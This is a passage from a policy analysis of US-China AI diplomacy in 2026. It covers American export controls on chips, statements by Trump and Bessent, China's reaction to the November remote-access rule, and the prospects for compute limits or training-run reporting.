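After the September summit, Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the country was at least a year ahead of China and did not want to open up its technology. That position conflicts with a compute ceiling, which would slow development, and with inspections, which would open laboratories to outsiders.

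American domestic policy supports the same conclusion. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licence or advance approval. A treaty with a licensing threshold would require Washington to impose such a licence on its own companies. But the government did use compulsion that same month, when it stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the company's newest models.

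Bessent has been more open to cooperation, within limits. In his 10 November speech, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The two governments' stated positions are closest on testing before release, because China's Action Plan also asks for risk testing and the mutual recognition of assessments.

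Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access to chips, the newest restriction on China. The Treasury, which leads the talks on shared AI risks, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. In principle this would make a bargain over chips and limits easier, since the same official handles both, but Chinese officials could see it as confirmation that Washington treats safety and containment as one policy.

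In his interview of 20 November, Bessent gave no sign of offering such a bargain. He said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That rules out both loosening and tightening for now. Some in Congress want more controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

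American opinion is divided. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. A future administration might agree with her. It would also be unfair to trust American statements while doubting China's. The United States signed the Delhi declaration the day after Kratsios rejected global governance, but this did not contradict him because the declaration was voluntary and contained no commitment to regulate.

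### How China reacted to the November rule

The November rule gave Beijing a chance to show whether it would cooperate on safety while the chip controls remained. China's foreign ministry said the rule ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua. The AI items both governments announced in September did not concern chips, so the ministry probably meant the general promise of stable relations. The commerce ministry made the same complaint but also said it hoped to settle the dispute through consultation, Global Times reports.

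Two days later Xi received Trump warmly and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. In the published account, he did not make this conditional on withdrawal of the rule. This is some evidence against the strict version of the conditional reading, in which Beijing would refuse to discuss safety until it got its chips. But Xi was asking only for communication, which he could sensibly offer without conditions while still demanding chips in return for a limit that required China to give something up.

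Economic interests are another explanation for his restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping a "spiral of additional export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If she is right, China would have kept the summit friendly whatever it thought about AI safety.

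### An offer that nobody has made

No government is publicly known to have formally proposed a compute limit to China. The UN Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate one, WAICO's published functions do not include one, and the announced results of the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 do not mention one. The detailed proposals come from researchers and campaigners, and the best-known call for a slowdown came from a company executive who also wanted tighter chip controls on China. A confidential proposal is possible, but it would be surprising from the Trump administration because Trump says he will not put on the brakes.

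On the public record, the United States has refused more clearly than China has. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen would rule out almost any binding international limit, while Chinese officials have objected to particular American measures and asked for human control in general terms. Part of the difference may be that China has had no offer to respond to. As long as Washington rejects global rules, Beijing can support them without saying which ones it would obey. Beijing's request for human control would be better evidence of willingness if it had also accepted a specific obligation, such as declaring its largest data centres or reporting a training run in advance.

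China's silence on compute limits is equally weak evidence of opposition. A government gains little by responding to a hypothetical treaty, and anything it said would weaken its bargaining position if talks began. Even a refusal would be hard to interpret, because Beijing might be rejecting the ceiling, the inspections, the exclusion from chip supply or the government that proposed it. Proposing the measures separately would make its reasons clearer. If China refused a mutual duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which would not reduce anyone's compute, a guaranteed supply of chips would be unlikely to persuade it to accept a ceiling. If it accepted the duty but refused a ceiling until the chip controls ended, the main obstacle would be access to chips.
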